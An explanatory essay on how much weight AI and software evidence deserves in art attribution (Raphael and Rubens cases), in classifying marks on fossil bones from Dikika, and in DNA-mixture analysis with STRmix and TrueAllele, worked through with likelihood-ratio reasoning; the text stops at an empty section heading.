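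### Two answers about a Raphael

The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of the Virgin and Child whose faces closely resemble those in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna* in Dresden. The collector George Lester Winward bought it in 1981, and a trust he set up now owns it. Early in 2023 a team from the universities of Bradford and Nottingham compared the faces in the two pictures with face-recognition software. It rated the two Virgins 97% similar and the two children 86% similar. Hassan Ugail, the Bradford computer scientist who ran the analysis, told Scientific American (*Mystery Portrait May Be a Raphael, Artificial Intelligence Suggests*) that the chances that one artist painted both were "very, very high".

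These percentages measure how similar two faces are, not the probability that the same artist painted them. Face-recognition software learns to match photographs of one person despite changes in angle, lighting and image quality, so it learns to ignore much of what distinguishes one painter's rendering of a face from another's. A copyist is also trying to reproduce the face. Ugail treats faces as identical when they are more than 75% similar, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Identifies Long Overlooked Raphael Masterpiece*. If good copies pass that threshold as often as second versions by Raphael would, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence either way.

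The close match might even count against Raphael, in the view of Cammy Brothers, a historian of Renaissance art. She told Scientific American that the Tondo is "not in any interesting way a variation" on the Dresden picture and is a later copy. Running the software on known copies of the *Sistine Madonna* would have been an obvious control. Ugail conceded that "there is a point here" when Popovici raised this, and said that the team had not tested known copies or Madonnas by different artists.

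Art Recognition's model gave an 85% probability that Raphael did not paint the Tondo. Popovici attributed the disagreement to design, because her system uses how a face is painted as well as brushstrokes, colour and the placement of objects. Bradford later built a model more like hers. According to Art Recognition, Bradford's model was trained on 49 images (the company's used more than 100) and had no imitation Madonnas among its negative examples.

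Popovici is right about the face comparison, and the choice of negative examples is a fair criticism of the newer Bradford model. But several of the critics' objections also apply to her system. Karen Thomas, a paintings conservator, told The Art Newspaper that comparing a well-preserved area of one picture with a restored area of another is "a false equivalency". One Raphael specialist complained that nobody reporting on these results asks what material the software is working from. For the Tondo, Art Recognition worked from an image available online. Elgammal and Finnefrock (2021) warn in *Is AI really ready to solve the problems* that networks can pick up the traces of a particular camera or file format and then reject a picture because of how it was photographed.

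Neither system can take the other evidence into account. Howell Edwards of the University of Bradford found pigments characteristic of Renaissance painting in the Tondo, including a yellow called massicot, and concluded that it was probably not a later copy. This helps date the painting but is much less useful for identifying the painter, because a sixteenth-century copyist would have used pigments from the same period. According to Kallir, forensic tests may rule out an attribution but cannot establish one. For example, a pigment that did not exist in Raphael's lifetime would rule him out regardless of the similarity score.

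### Pictures by several hands

A percentage for a whole painting is especially hard to interpret when the painter ran a workshop. In 2021 Art Recognition gave a 91.78% probability that Rubens did not paint *Samson and Delilah* in the National Gallery in London. It gave a 98.76% probability that he did paint *View of Het Steen in the Early Morning*, in the same museum. Elgammal and Finnefrock, who both work on technical methods of attribution, called the probabilities "oddly precise" and asked for the method to be peer reviewed. They also pointed out that several assistants sometimes worked on one Rubens. A low score might mean that a different artist painted the picture, or that Rubens designed it and painted only part. Nobody seems to have doubted *Het Steen*, so that result is weak evidence of how the model handles contested pictures.

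The National Gallery has kept its attribution. It told Holland that a study using imaging and other technical methods supports the attribution, and that no Rubens specialist doubts the picture. Popovici said the museum "didn't want to talk" to her about the result.

Scoring patches separately should help. Art Recognition did this with a version of Rubens's *The Bath of Diana* in a French private collection, long thought to be a copy. Harris (2025), in *Did AI just authenticate a version of one of Rubens's most famous works?*, gives the results for 29 patches:

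| Score for Rubens | Patches | Company's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | 10 | clearly authentic |
| 60–80% | 8 | authentic |
| 50–60% | 7 | inconclusive |
| Below 50% | 4 | clearly not authentic |

The software gave a negative result for the figure of Diana herself. Popovici concluded that the picture is partly by Rubens and suggested that his workshop might have done the rest. Nils Büttner chairs the Centrum Rubenianum, which produces the catalogue raisonné of Rubens's works. He called the software good but rejected the conclusion, saying that a condition report makes it clear the picture "is not the real thing".

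The cut-offs are lopsided, since a patch scoring 51% is inconclusive but one scoring 49% is "clearly" not by Rubens. The larger problem is that a mixed map has two possible explanations. Rubens may have painted some areas and not others, or one copyist may have painted everything and the network may score his work inconsistently. To tell these apart, the company would need to show the maps its network produces for pictures known to be wholly by copyists, and for collaborations where documents record who painted which part.

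Popovici replied to Büttner that specialists change their minds too. The Rubenianum had accepted a fragment of the same composition in Rotterdam in the 1990s and questioned it in 2016. This is a fair point, but it also weakens the case for the software, which learns from specialists' lists.

To examine whether more than one artist painted the *Madonna della Rosa*, Ugail's group scored its faces separately in a peer-reviewed 2023 article in *Heritage Science*. Only Joseph's came out as probably not by Raphael, which agrees with scholars who had already thought that face weaker. But the model's reported accuracy was for recognising Raphael's paintings, and the method usually works on whole pictures, as ScienceAlert explains. Its accuracy on single faces could differ, and can't be established from one painting with no known answer.

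Elgammal and Finnefrock point out that workshop pictures have one advantage for this research. Both painters worked on the same picture, so differences between pictures cannot distort the comparison of their work.

Restoration creates a similar problem. Charney told Leeman about a supposed Monet that the software rejected. The company's art historians then found in an archive that someone had restored a large area in the centre, and when they excluded it, the software accepted the picture. Excluding it may well have been right, but if a company looks for restorations only after unwelcome results, more of its errors will be false acceptances. It would be better to mark the damaged areas before running the model.

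### Clients, closed models and replication

Holland reports that Art Recognition's customers often include owners who hope to sell under-researched paintings. The *Lute Player* test is less clear-cut, because Charney describes it as made for an episode of his podcast, but Whitfield owned the picture and had a great deal to gain. By March 2025 the company said it had completed more than 500 evaluations, and the public hears about only some of them. Owners have every reason to publicise a good result and can keep a bad one private.

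Owners also submit many pictures that are not genuine. Kallir, who compiled the catalogue raisonné of Egon Schiele, receives more than 100 submissions a year and says that around 95% are fakes, forgeries or misattributions. If software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity assessed 1,000 such pictures, it would accept 45 of the 50 genuine ones and 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of the accepted pictures would be genuine.

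Sometimes the public learns only that an AI analysis was done. In 2026 a group of art historians presented a privately owned *Archimedes* as a painting by Caravaggio that his friend Mario Minniti completed. The press release, OTS's *Italian experts present Archimedes as a Caravaggio painting* (2026), lists an AI analysis by Ugail as part of the authentication but gives no result.

The company's output has already influenced the market, at least for cheap works. In late 2024 a Swiss auction house used the company's research to support the sale of three works. One was a watercolour, supposedly by Marianne von Werefkin, that had little other evidence behind it and sold for 15,000 Swiss francs. The software's output probably mattered far more there than it has for *The Lute Player*, because there was no body of specialist opinion and documents to weigh against it.

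Sharon Hecker, an art historian and curator, told Holland that she would need to be able to repeat a study with the same dataset and get the same result. Commercially sensitive models and datasets prevent this. The company has partly addressed the problem. It released its full Raphael training set after the Tondo dispute, and the *Framework* tells developers to disclose their methods and data sources and to seek peer review or independent replication. The *Framework* also says that AI "should not be viewed as a final arbiter of authenticity", which is hard to reconcile with selling the software as a tie breaker.

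Popovici's best evidence that the software works is its performance on paintings by Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German forger who fooled buyers, galleries and auctioneers. She ran the company's models on numerous Beltracchi paintings and says that "everything came out as fake", with very high probabilities. A test should include forgeries that are this hard to detect. The strength of the evidence depends on whether any of the forgeries had been in the training sets, and on how many genuine works the same models also rejected.

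Even full replication in Hecker's sense would not show how well the software separates originals from close copies. Someone who reruns the same network on the same images will get the same 85.7%, including any error caused by the labels or the photographs. A blind test would measure the software's accuracy better. An outside group could collect close copies, workshop pictures and Caravaggios that were not used in training, photograph them all in the same way, and ask the company to score them without telling it which are which. There may be only a few dozen suitable pictures, so the result would be imprecise.

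## Cut marks, tooth marks and trampling marks on fossil bones

Researchers can make as many marked bones as they like to test software on, which they can't do with Caravaggio's paintings. They butcher a cow with a stone flake or give a bone to a lion, so they know for certain what made each mark. But they want to classify marks on fossils, which differ from fresh test bones in many ways.

### Two bones from Dikika

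In 2010 Shannon McPherron and colleagues attributed marks on two bones from Dikika, in Ethiopia, to butchery with stone tools. The bones are between 3.3 and 3.4 million years old. In the same year Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo, Pickering and Bunn argued that trampling in coarse sediment had probably made the marks. Other researchers have suggested that crocodiles made them.

The answer affects estimates of when our ancestors started eating meat. According to *A comparative bone surface modification database for revealing the origins and evolution* (2026), marks on bones are often the only direct evidence of meat-eating from such early sites. Another early set of cut marks, from Bouri-Hata in Ethiopia, is about 2.5 million years old, and specialists question some of those too. Without the Dikika marks, the evidence for butchery might start almost a million years later.

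In the early 1980s, researchers thought they could identify a cut mark by a V-shaped groove with fine parallel scratches inside it. Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano (2018) recount in *Distinguishing butchery cut marks from crocodile bite marks through machine learning methods* how researchers then discovered that trampling can produce the same features, and later that crocodiles and vultures can too. Specialists do not classify such marks consistently. In a test described by the anthropologist Erik Otárola-Castillo, researchers sent marked bones to various experts and got inconsistent assessments back (quoted in Purdue University, 2017).

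At Dikika, however, the two sides agreed about how some of the marks looked. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Pickering and Bunn accepted that two marks, A1 and A2, on one of the bones looked very much like cut marks, and wrote that in a less contentious setting they "would likely be accepted as genuine cut marks". They had doubts because both bones also carried probable trampling damage, because the sediment was coarse, and because the bones were older than any known stone tools. These are reasons for starting with low prior odds of butchery, and an algorithm that analyzes only the groove can't assess them. The third reason weakened in 2015, when Harmand reported 3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Kenya, although Domínguez-Rodrigo and Alcalá replied that they wanted more evidence.

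### The 2020 classifier

Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence provides greater accuracy in the classification of modern and ancient*, trained neural networks to sort photographs of marks into three kinds. They used 657 marks of known origin:

- 488 cut marks, which they made with 22 flint flakes while butchering cow bones
- 106 tooth marks from lions and wolves
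- 63 trampling marks, which people made by stepping on bones in sand or gravel.

The researchers photographed every mark at the same magnification, lighting and angle, cropped each picture to the groove and its edges, and trained seven neural networks on about 70% of the pictures. The best was VGG16, which its developers had already trained on more than a million photographs of other things. The researchers reported that it classified 92% of the remaining marks correctly, compared with 63% for human analysts.

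The 63% comes from an earlier test. *Deep learning and taphonomy* (Cifuentes-Alcobendas and Domínguez-Rodrigo, 2019) describes that test as covering only cut marks and trampling marks, so the analysts had one fewer possible answer to choose from. But if they saw the same 79 marks as the algorithm in that study, their collection was also more evenly balanced, and always answering "trampling" would have scored 53%. In the 2020 test, 152 of the 211 marks were cut marks, so a program that always answered "cut mark" would have scored 72%, compared with 74% for two of the seven models.

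The published rates for VGG16 are detailed enough to work out what it did with each kind of mark:

| True cause | Marks | Classified as cut | Classified as tooth | Classified as trampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 152 | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Teeth | 36 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Trampling | 23 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

That is 189 correct answers, or 90% (the article's text gives 92%). The network identified every cut mark but only 7 of the 23 trampling marks, and it mistook more of the trampling marks for tooth marks than it identified correctly. The average of the success rates for the three types of mark is 71%.

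Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues regard this pattern of errors as an advantage for archaeology because the network never mistook a cut mark for a trampling mark, which is reassuring if the main concern is missing evidence of butchery. The opposite error matters more to anyone worried about a false claim of butchery. The network classified 30% of trampling marks as cut marks, so a "cut mark" verdict has a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3 when the alternative is trampling.

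A verdict of "trampling" looks like much stronger evidence. The network gave that answer for 30% of the trampling marks and for none of the 152 cut marks. Zero out of 152 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, so a cautious estimate of the ratio is 30/2, or 15 in favour of trampling. The 30% is very uncertain, however, because the test included only 23 trampling marks. A scholar who was 80% sure that a mark was a cut mark should drop to about 21% if this network classifies it as trampling, provided that the mark and the photograph resemble those in the test.

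Even these figures may overstate the network's accuracy. The researchers chose the best of seven models by its score on the same marks that they used to report its accuracy. They also seem to have split the collection by image, not by tool. Each flake made about 22 cut marks, so most flakes would have left marks in both the training and test sets, and the test is weak evidence of how well the network classifies marks from a new tool. The kinds of mark also came from different experiments. The cut marks were all on cow bones, while at least some of the trampling marks were on deer bones. Cropping the pictures reduces the risk that the network learned to recognise the type of bone, but may not remove it.

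### Reading the Dikika photographs

Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues then ran VGG16 on photographs from the 2010 Dikika publication, for which McPherron's team had asked three analysts to classify marks independently. All three had identified mark E as a cut mark, but the network classified it with high confidence as a trampling mark. It gave the same answer for mark D, another supposed cut mark. Two analysts had found mark G1 unidentifiable and the third had called it a cut mark, but the network classified it as a tooth mark.

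The network also classified H and I as trampling marks. McPherron's team had interpreted both as percussion marks, which people make by hitting a bone with a stone, and thought one might include a cut mark as well. The network had no category for percussion marks, so it could not have classified either mark as one. Its results for H and I are very weak evidence against percussion, unless someone tests how it classifies known percussion marks.

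The most informative result is that the network classified the groove A2 differently in two photographs. In a relatively good photograph, it classified A2 as a cut mark with high probability. In another, taken from a different angle and at a different magnification, it classified A2 as a tooth mark (and A1 as trampling). Since the groove itself had not changed, at least one of the classifications of A2 is wrong.

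The researchers had trained and tested the network on sharp microscope images taken in one standard way, but the Dikika photographs were coarser and came from various angles and distances, a mismatch known as domain shift. The researchers had also kept only 106 of their 418 tooth marks and 63 of more than 200 trampling marks, mainly because the other images were distorted or out of focus. Many of the Dikika photographs would probably have failed the same screening. The marks themselves may also differ, because the test marks were on fresh bone and most of the trampling marks came from sand, whereas the Dikika sediments contain gravel.

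A likelihood ratio of 15 requires the network to classify almost no cut marks as trampling. Suppose that on poor photographs it misclassified 20% of cut marks as trampling and still classified 30% of trampling marks correctly. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the scholar who had been 80% sure that mark E was a cut mark should still be 73% sure. Nobody knows the real error rate for these photographs. Researchers could easily estimate the effect of angle and resolution by taking new photographs of the 211 test marks to match the Dikika pictures and running the network again. It would also be wrong to count D, E, H and I as four separate pieces of evidence for trampling, because one fault in the photographs could have caused all four classifications.

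The researchers acknowledged much of this. They called all their results on fossils strictly preliminary, said that poor resolution made the classifications of A1 and A2 on the second photograph unreliable, and asked for new high-resolution pictures taken by their own protocol. The same warning applies to their results from other sites. The network's results supported butchery for three marks from Madagascar, but not for two of the supposedly oldest cut marks in Europe.

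They also suggested how trampling could have made A2 look like a cut mark. In an earlier experiment, they had produced similar marks by trampling bones on gravel, and the network's training data included very few marks of this kind. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it for a result that contradicted their own interpretation of the fossils, much as Art Recognition looked for restoration after its software had rejected a Monet. Even if the "cut mark" result for A2 is correct, it adds little, because Domínguez-Rodrigo had already agreed in 2010 that the mark looked like one.

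### Copies of the test marks in the training data

In a 2018 study, Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano had reported an even more impressive result in distinguishing crocodile bites from cut marks and trampling marks. They described 633 marks (351 cut marks, 224 trampling marks and 58 crocodile bites) by up to 17 features, such as the shape of the groove and whether there were tooth pits nearby. Five of their eight algorithms classified every test mark correctly.

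The researchers enlarged their collection of 633 marks by bootstrapping, which meant drawing a sample of 10,000 and putting each mark back after drawing it. They split this sample only afterwards, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. On average, each original mark appears about 16 times in the sample, with about 11 copies in the training part. The chance that a mark in the test part has no copy in the training part is roughly one in 60,000. An algorithm could therefore get a perfect score by memorising the answers, without learning anything that would help with a new mark.

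Data leakage occurs when information about the test items reaches an algorithm during training. McPherron, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning, bootstrapping, null models*, argued that the way the researchers had bootstrapped the data probably explained the 100% result. Abellán and colleagues replied the same year that the algorithms did equally well on the original 633 marks without bootstrapping.

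Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano (2025), in *On bootstrapping, data overfitting and crocodiles*, then tried to explain why. The 633 marks had only 116 different descriptions between them. Accuracy was 88–98% when they split the marks before bootstrapping, which is the correct order, and 86–98% in the original order.

This is a reasonable answer to the narrow claim that bootstrapping had inflated the score. If the collection already contains many identical descriptions, adding more copies makes little difference. An algorithm can also legitimately use the fact that two separate marks look alike. But 116 descriptions capture much less of the variety in real marks than "10,000 marks" suggests, and a smaller set of three features produced only four descriptions. The result also depends on other analysts describing new marks in the same way, and Domínguez-Rodrigo's own 2017 study found that analysts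 often disagree about these features.

The 2025 reply contained a leak of its own. It reported that 1,000 models, each using three features and its own random split of the marks, had all reached 100% accuracy. According to *A comparative bone surface modification database*, the published code had accidentally included the correct answer among the features. Without it, accuracy fell to about 85%. That is still far better than always guessing the most common of the four categories, which made up only 39% of the collection, but about one mark in seven was misclassified. Outsiders could find the mistake only because Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano had published their data and code, which few researchers in this field do.

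### Old images and new marks

A separate dispute concerns neural networks that classify photographs of marks. In *Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision Is Not Yet the Answer to Taphonomic Equifinality* ("equifinality" means that different causes can leave the same trace), Courtenay, Vanderesse and colleagues (2024) re-examined three published collections of these images and trained networks on them again. The networks did worse on new data than the earlier studies had suggested. Courtenay and colleagues also considered the quality of all three collections far from ideal for any kind of analysis.

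Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing deep learning (and meta-learning) computer vision as an efficient method*, replied that the replication was at fault. They said that Courtenay's team had made the training set only 20% larger than the test set, which left the networks too little to learn from, and had introduced coding errors when preparing the images. They also repeated the original analyses with several safeguards, including one version with separate sets for training, choosing between models and final testing, and got almost the same results. The results also changed very little when they tested the original models on recently made marks.

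Both objections to the replication could explain poor scores, and a third group could check them by running the two teams' code. The test on recently made marks is the most direct answer to Courtenay's claim about new data, but it does not show how the networks perform on fossils. Domínguez-Rodrigo's team accepts that the original models were pilot studies, limited by the quality and number of their images. The two sides therefore agree that the image collections are inadequate, but still dispute how well the networks handle new experimental marks. The agreement is more important for Dikika, because the fossil photographs were worse than the training images.

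Courtenay's earlier work had similar problems. In 2020 he and his colleagues reported 100% accuracy in separating cut marks from trampling marks. *A comparative bone surface modification database* criticises that study for bootstrapping the data and condensing the measurements into a few summary variables before setting aside the test marks. Condensing first usually leaks less information about the test marks than bootstrapping first, which copies whole marks. A single right-handed person had also made all the cut marks, always at a right angle to the bone, so they were probably much more alike than marks from real butchery.

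### The open database

Researchers at Colorado State University, the University of Michigan and the Smithsonian Institution built the database, which contains 946 experimental marks: 411 cut marks, 313 tooth marks, 132 trampling marks and 90 percussion marks. To make the trampling marks, they scattered pieces of cow bone in corrals and let 25 to 30 heifers walk on them for half an hour. They scanned every mark in three dimensions, took 12 measurements, and published the data and code.

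Two statistical models sorted the marks into the four kinds with 76% and 74% accuracy. A model that only had to separate cut marks from trampling marks got 79%, and one for tooth marks and percussion marks got 83%. These figures are lower than the 92% reported in 2020, but the tests differ a lot. Always answering "cut mark" would score only 43% on this collection, and the marks come from a wider range of tools and animals. The lower figures therefore don't show that photographs work better than scans.

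The 76% model misclassified 64 of the 411 cut marks (16%) as trampling and correctly classified 74 of the 132 trampling marks (56%). Its verdict of "trampling" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, compared with the 15 or more that the 2020 results implied. After that verdict, the scholar who was initially 80% confident that the mark was a cut mark would be 53% confident instead of 21%, and would still lean slightly towards butchery.

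McPherron's team had suggested that early butchers at Dikika might have used naturally occurring stones without shaping them. The database includes 22 cut marks made with unmodified stones, and the 76% model classified 16 of them (73%) as tooth marks. It classified real tooth marks as tooth marks only slightly more often, 81% of the time. If the Dikika butchers did use such stones, a "tooth mark" result from this model would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and would provide almost no evidence against butchery. Twenty-two marks made by one person are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. But the cut marks used to train the 2020 network were all made with flint flakes, so it might make the same mistake on marks like G1.

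### Algorithms built by a party to the dispute

Domínguez-Rodrigo was lead author on the paper that attributed the Dikika marks to trampling, and he later led the team that built the 2020 classifier. McPherron was lead author on the paper that attributed them to butchery, and later on the 2022 criticism. Several of the critics also have their own methods. According to Purdue University, Otárola-Castillo and McPherron had been working with two colleagues on improved ways of analysing marks. Goldman's advice to look for signs of interest does not help a layperson much here, because both sides have an interest.

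The best-known critic of the 2018 study had a stake in the Dikika marks, but that hardly matters for the arguments about leakage. Anyone with the data can check whether copies of the test marks were in the training set.

Interests matter more when researchers choose which marks to train the network on. If the 2020 collection had included many more trampling marks from gravel, which can closely resemble cut marks, the network might have classified A2 as trampling on both photographs. If it had included cuts made with unmodified stones, the network might have classified some of the other marks as cuts. Either team could choose a training collection in good faith, following its own view of what happened at Dikika, and get a network whose classifications tend to support that view. Those classifications would partly reflect the team's opinion, even without any leak or coding error.

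The 2026 database paper still describes Dikika as an open debate, so the classifier does not seem to have settled much. In a more useful test, both teams would first agree on which marks to train the classifier on, including those from gravel trampling, unmodified stones, percussion and crocodile bites. They would also have to choose the model and set the rules for photographing the fossils before anyone saw a result. That could settle which known marks the fossil marks most resemble, but the teams would still have to argue about how likely it is that anyone was butchering animals at Dikika 3.4 million years ago.

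## DNA mixtures and two programs that disagreed

Forensic laboratories use software to work out whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample that contains DNA from several people. These programs report a likelihood ratio directly, whereas the confidence score from the software for paintings has to be converted into one. Two widely used programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave very different ratios for a drug package in a federal case in California. STRmix reported that the DNA data were 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed to the sample than if he had. TrueAllele reported that they were at least 1.2 million times more probable.

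### Why analysts disagree about mixtures

A forensic DNA profile covers about 20 places in the genome, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats. Everyone has two versions (alleles) at each locus, one from each parent, and analysts name an allele by its number of repeats. A laboratory copies the DNA many times, and a machine plots each allele as a peak, which is taller where there was more DNA.

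One person produces one or two peaks at a locus, and two people produce up to four. The peaks do not show who contributed which allele. Peaks at 11, 12 and 14 might come from one person with 11 and 12 and another with two copies of 14, or from one person with 11 and 14 and another with 12 and 14. Peak heights help distinguish these possibilities if one person left much more DNA than the other.

Small samples are much harder to read. As *Developments in forensic DNA analysis* explains, low-level mixtures often have missing alleles (drop-out), extra ones (drop-in) and unequal peaks for one person's two alleles. Copying also produces small false peaks, called stutter, next to the real ones, and these can look like DNA from someone who contributed very little. Suppose a suspect has alleles 14 and 17 and the sample shows only 14. An analyst who thinks the 17 dropped out may include him, while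 another who thinks there was enough DNA for it to show may exclude him.

In 2013 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an exercise called MIX13 to test how consistently laboratories interpret DNA mixtures. *NIST Interlaboratory Studies Involving DNA Mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* (Butler, Kline and Coble, 2018) reports that 108 laboratories received data from five mock cases with two, three or four contributors, some of them potentially related. Everyone worked from the same plotted peaks, so differences in laboratory technique could not explain any disagreement. Interpretations still varied widely, both between and within laboratories.

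A later reanalysis, *NIST Inter-Laboratory Studies Involving DNA Mixtures (MIX13)*, compared four modern programs with an older method, the combined probability of inclusion. That method estimates the share of the population an analyst would have to include as possible contributors. It worked for cases 1 and 4, if the analyst assumed two donors, but failed on cases 2 and 3. All four programs could handle cases 1 to 4 without difficulty. This is good evidence that software helps with some mixtures that simpler methods can't handle, but weaker evidence about very small samples, where the right interpretation of a faint peak is uncertain.

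### How the software calculates a ratio

Programs like STRmix and TrueAllele do what forensic scientists call probabilistic genotyping. They don't classify each allele as present or absent and then count matches. They work roughly like this:

1. The analyst supplies the peaks and says how many people probably contributed.
2. The program proposes combinations of genotypes (pairs of alleles) that those people might have, and predicts the peaks that each combination would produce.
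3. It gives more weight to combinations whose predicted peaks fit the observed ones better.
4. It calculates how probable the observed peaks are if the suspect is one of the contributors, and how probable they are if an unknown person takes his place. The second calculation uses the frequency of each allele in a reference population.
5. It divides the first probability by the second, and combines the results from all the loci.

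The resulting ratio concerns only whether the suspect's DNA is in the sample. The Federal Judicial Center stresses in its guide for judges that the ratio is not a probability of guilt or innocence.

An invented example with one contributor and one locus shows how much the model of missing signals can matter. The suspect has alleles 14 and 17, the sample shows only 14, and 14 makes up 10% of alleles in the population. Call the chance that any single allele drops out d, and assume that alleles drop out independently. If the suspect left the DNA, the 14 appeared and the 17 dropped out, which has probability d(1 − d). If a stranger did, he either has two copies of 14 or has one and lost his other allele:

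likelihood ratio = d(1 − d) / [0.01 × (1 − d²) + 0.18 × d(1 − d)]

With a drop-out chance of 50%, the ratio is about 4.8, which favours the suspect being the contributor. The ratio for the same peak falls to about 0.46 if the chance is 0.5%, which counts against the suspect being the contributor. Small differences also compound across loci, so two programs that differ by a factor of two in the same direction at each of 20 loci will differ by a factor of about a million overall.

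Other choices also affect the result. Laboratories usually set a threshold, in relative fluorescence units (rfu), and ignore peaks below it because they might be noise. Analysts must decide how many people contributed, and the choice of reference population changes how surprising a match would be. According to *When algorithms testify*, an analyst oversees the important decisions, so the process is not fully automatic.

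### The California drug package

The defendant asked for DNA tests on two drug packages, and the two programs' results differed most visibly for one of them. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, compared those results locus by locus. Both programs favored the conclusion that the defendant was not a contributor, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave ratios from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

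Thompson traced the gap to the threshold, differences in the models and their settings, the programs' estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed, and what he called an "ad hoc procedure" in TrueAllele for assigning ratios at some loci. He concluded that such analyses depend on many contestable assumptions.

Developers of both programs replied. The STRmix group did so in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). Mark Perlin, of TrueAllele's maker Cybergenetics, wrote with two forensic scientists (Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in their *Commentary on* Thompson's paper). Both replies included new runs of STRmix on the same data, which makes it possible to see how much each choice mattered:

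| Analysis | Threshold | Assumed contributors | Ratio against the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueAllele, as reported | none | 2 | 1.2–16.7 million |
| STRmix, as reported | 40 rfu | 2 | 24 |
| STRmix, Perlin's rerun | 90 rfu | 2 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, Perlin's rerun | 20 rfu | 2 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, Perlin's rerun | 10 rfu | 2 | 4.8 million |
| STRmix, developers' rerun | 25 rfu | 2 | about 125,000 |
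| STRmix, developers' rerun | 25 rfu | 3 | about 20 |
| STRmix, developers' rerun | 10 rfu | 3 | 4 |

The threshold had a large effect. At 40 rfu, STRmix used only 24 peaks, from 14 of the 21 loci, while TrueAllele used 210. None of the peaks above 40 rfu excluded the defendant. The evidence against his being a contributor was that some of his alleles were missing, which drop-out could explain. Another 11 peaks lay between 25 and 40 rfu, and seven of them did not match him. When STRmix could use those peaks, they provided evidence of a second person who was not the defendant. Two loci where this happened contributed ratios of about 45 and 32, which multiply to more than 1,400.

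Perlin and colleagues conclude that the difference in input explains the difference in output, which is probably right about most of the gap, since STRmix at 10 rfu gave a ratio within TrueAllele's range. But their summary, that more data yielded more information, does not quite fit their results. Going from 20 to 10 rfu gave STRmix 16 more peaks but made its ratio about six times weaker. At 10 rfu STRmix used only 54 peaks, about a quarter of TrueAllele's total, so the close agreement could also be partly due to differences that cancelled out by chance. Two people can have at most 84 alleles between them at 21 loci, so most of TrueAllele's 210 peaks must have been noise or artefacts. Its ratio therefore depends heavily on how well it models them.

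The assumed number of contributors mattered as much as the threshold. At 10 rfu, the ratio was 4.8 million assuming two contributors and 4 assuming three, although different teams did the two runs and may have used different settings. The STRmix group saw no sign of a third person in the data. They argue that adding one anyway tends to push the ratio towards 1, which can make a true non-contributor look more like a possible contributor.

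One way to deal with this uncertainty is to average the ratios, weighting each by the probability of that number of contributors if the defendant is not one of them. The STRmix group's ratios at 25 rfu, written as ratios in favour of his being a contributor, were 0.000008 for two people and 0.05 for three. The group expected the average to be close to the first figure because two people were much more probable. But even a 1% chance of three would raise the average to about 0.0005, or about 2,000 to 1 against him instead of 125,000 to 1. A small doubt about the number of contributors can therefore be enough to make a ratio in the hundreds of thousands unjustified. STRmix's own method for handling the uncertainty gave about 17,000 to 1 against him.

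The reported 24 comes from the lower bound of the range that STRmix calculated. Reporting the lower bound is cautious when the evidence points towards a suspect, but Thompson objected that it is the most extreme value when the evidence points away from the suspect. The STRmix group elsewhere gives the ratio in the case as 0.11, or about 9 to 1 against the defendant being a contributor, which is presumably the best estimate. The group said that the program does not give users the upper bound and that the analyst did nothing wrong.

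### Did the programs really disagree?

Both sets of developers say that the programs agreed, because both ratios supported excluding the defendant. That is a fair defence if the court needs to know only which side the DNA evidence favours, but the size of the ratio can matter a great deal to a juror who has other evidence. A juror who had put the odds at 9 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was on the package should lower that probability to about 27% after a ratio of 24, and to less than one in 100,000 after a ratio of 1.2 million. The best estimate, a ratio of about 9, would leave the juror at even odds.

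Thompson recommended rerunning the software with different thresholds and numbers of contributors to check whether the findings hold, and reporting any large differences. The STRmix group strongly disagreed. They said that a rerun cannot show which ratio is right, that laboratories set their thresholds in advance for good reasons, and that an analyst with a dozen ratios might choose the most convenient one. Mistaking an artefact for an allele can also do more damage than losing a real peak to the threshold.

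The STRmix group are right that trying other settings can't identify the correct ratio. But it can show that a ratio depends heavily on the settings, and a court would want to know that a figure moves from 24 to millions when a threshold changes. A laboratory could reduce the risk of picking settings to get a preferred result by choosing its main analysis and a few alternatives before seeing any results, and then reporting all of them.

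The prosecution had asked the court to exclude the STRmix result. The STRmix group believe this was the first such request by a prosecutor. The judge held a hearing but never ruled. According to Perlin and colleagues, the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, and the court accepted a plea agreement in March 2023. Since both programs favoured the defendant, their disagreement may have had little effect on the outcome.

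### People v. Hillary

Two rival programs gave more seriously conflicting results in *People v. Hillary*, a New York murder case that went to trial in 2016. For scrapings from under the victim's fingernails, STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of Oral Hillary being a contributor, while TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match. In an email quoted by the STRmix group, Perlin wrote that the loci at best cancelled each other out and that most runs gave a "solid negative match value". He wrote that Hillary could have contributed, but only about 1% to 5% of the DNA.

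The STRmix group suggest that TrueAllele's lower threshold would again explain the difference. Cybergenetics' *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024) says that changing the threshold moved STRmix's ratio a million-fold in this case too, and that at lower thresholds STRmix's results favoured Hillary. Cybergenetics sells TrueAllele, so this claim needs independent confirmation. If the claim is correct, a juror who heard only the reported ratio would have taken it as very strong evidence against Hillary without knowing that it depended on one setting.

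The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and later acquitted Hillary. The exclusion concerned whether anyone had shown that STRmix worked on that laboratory's data, and did not establish which program was right.

### What validation can show

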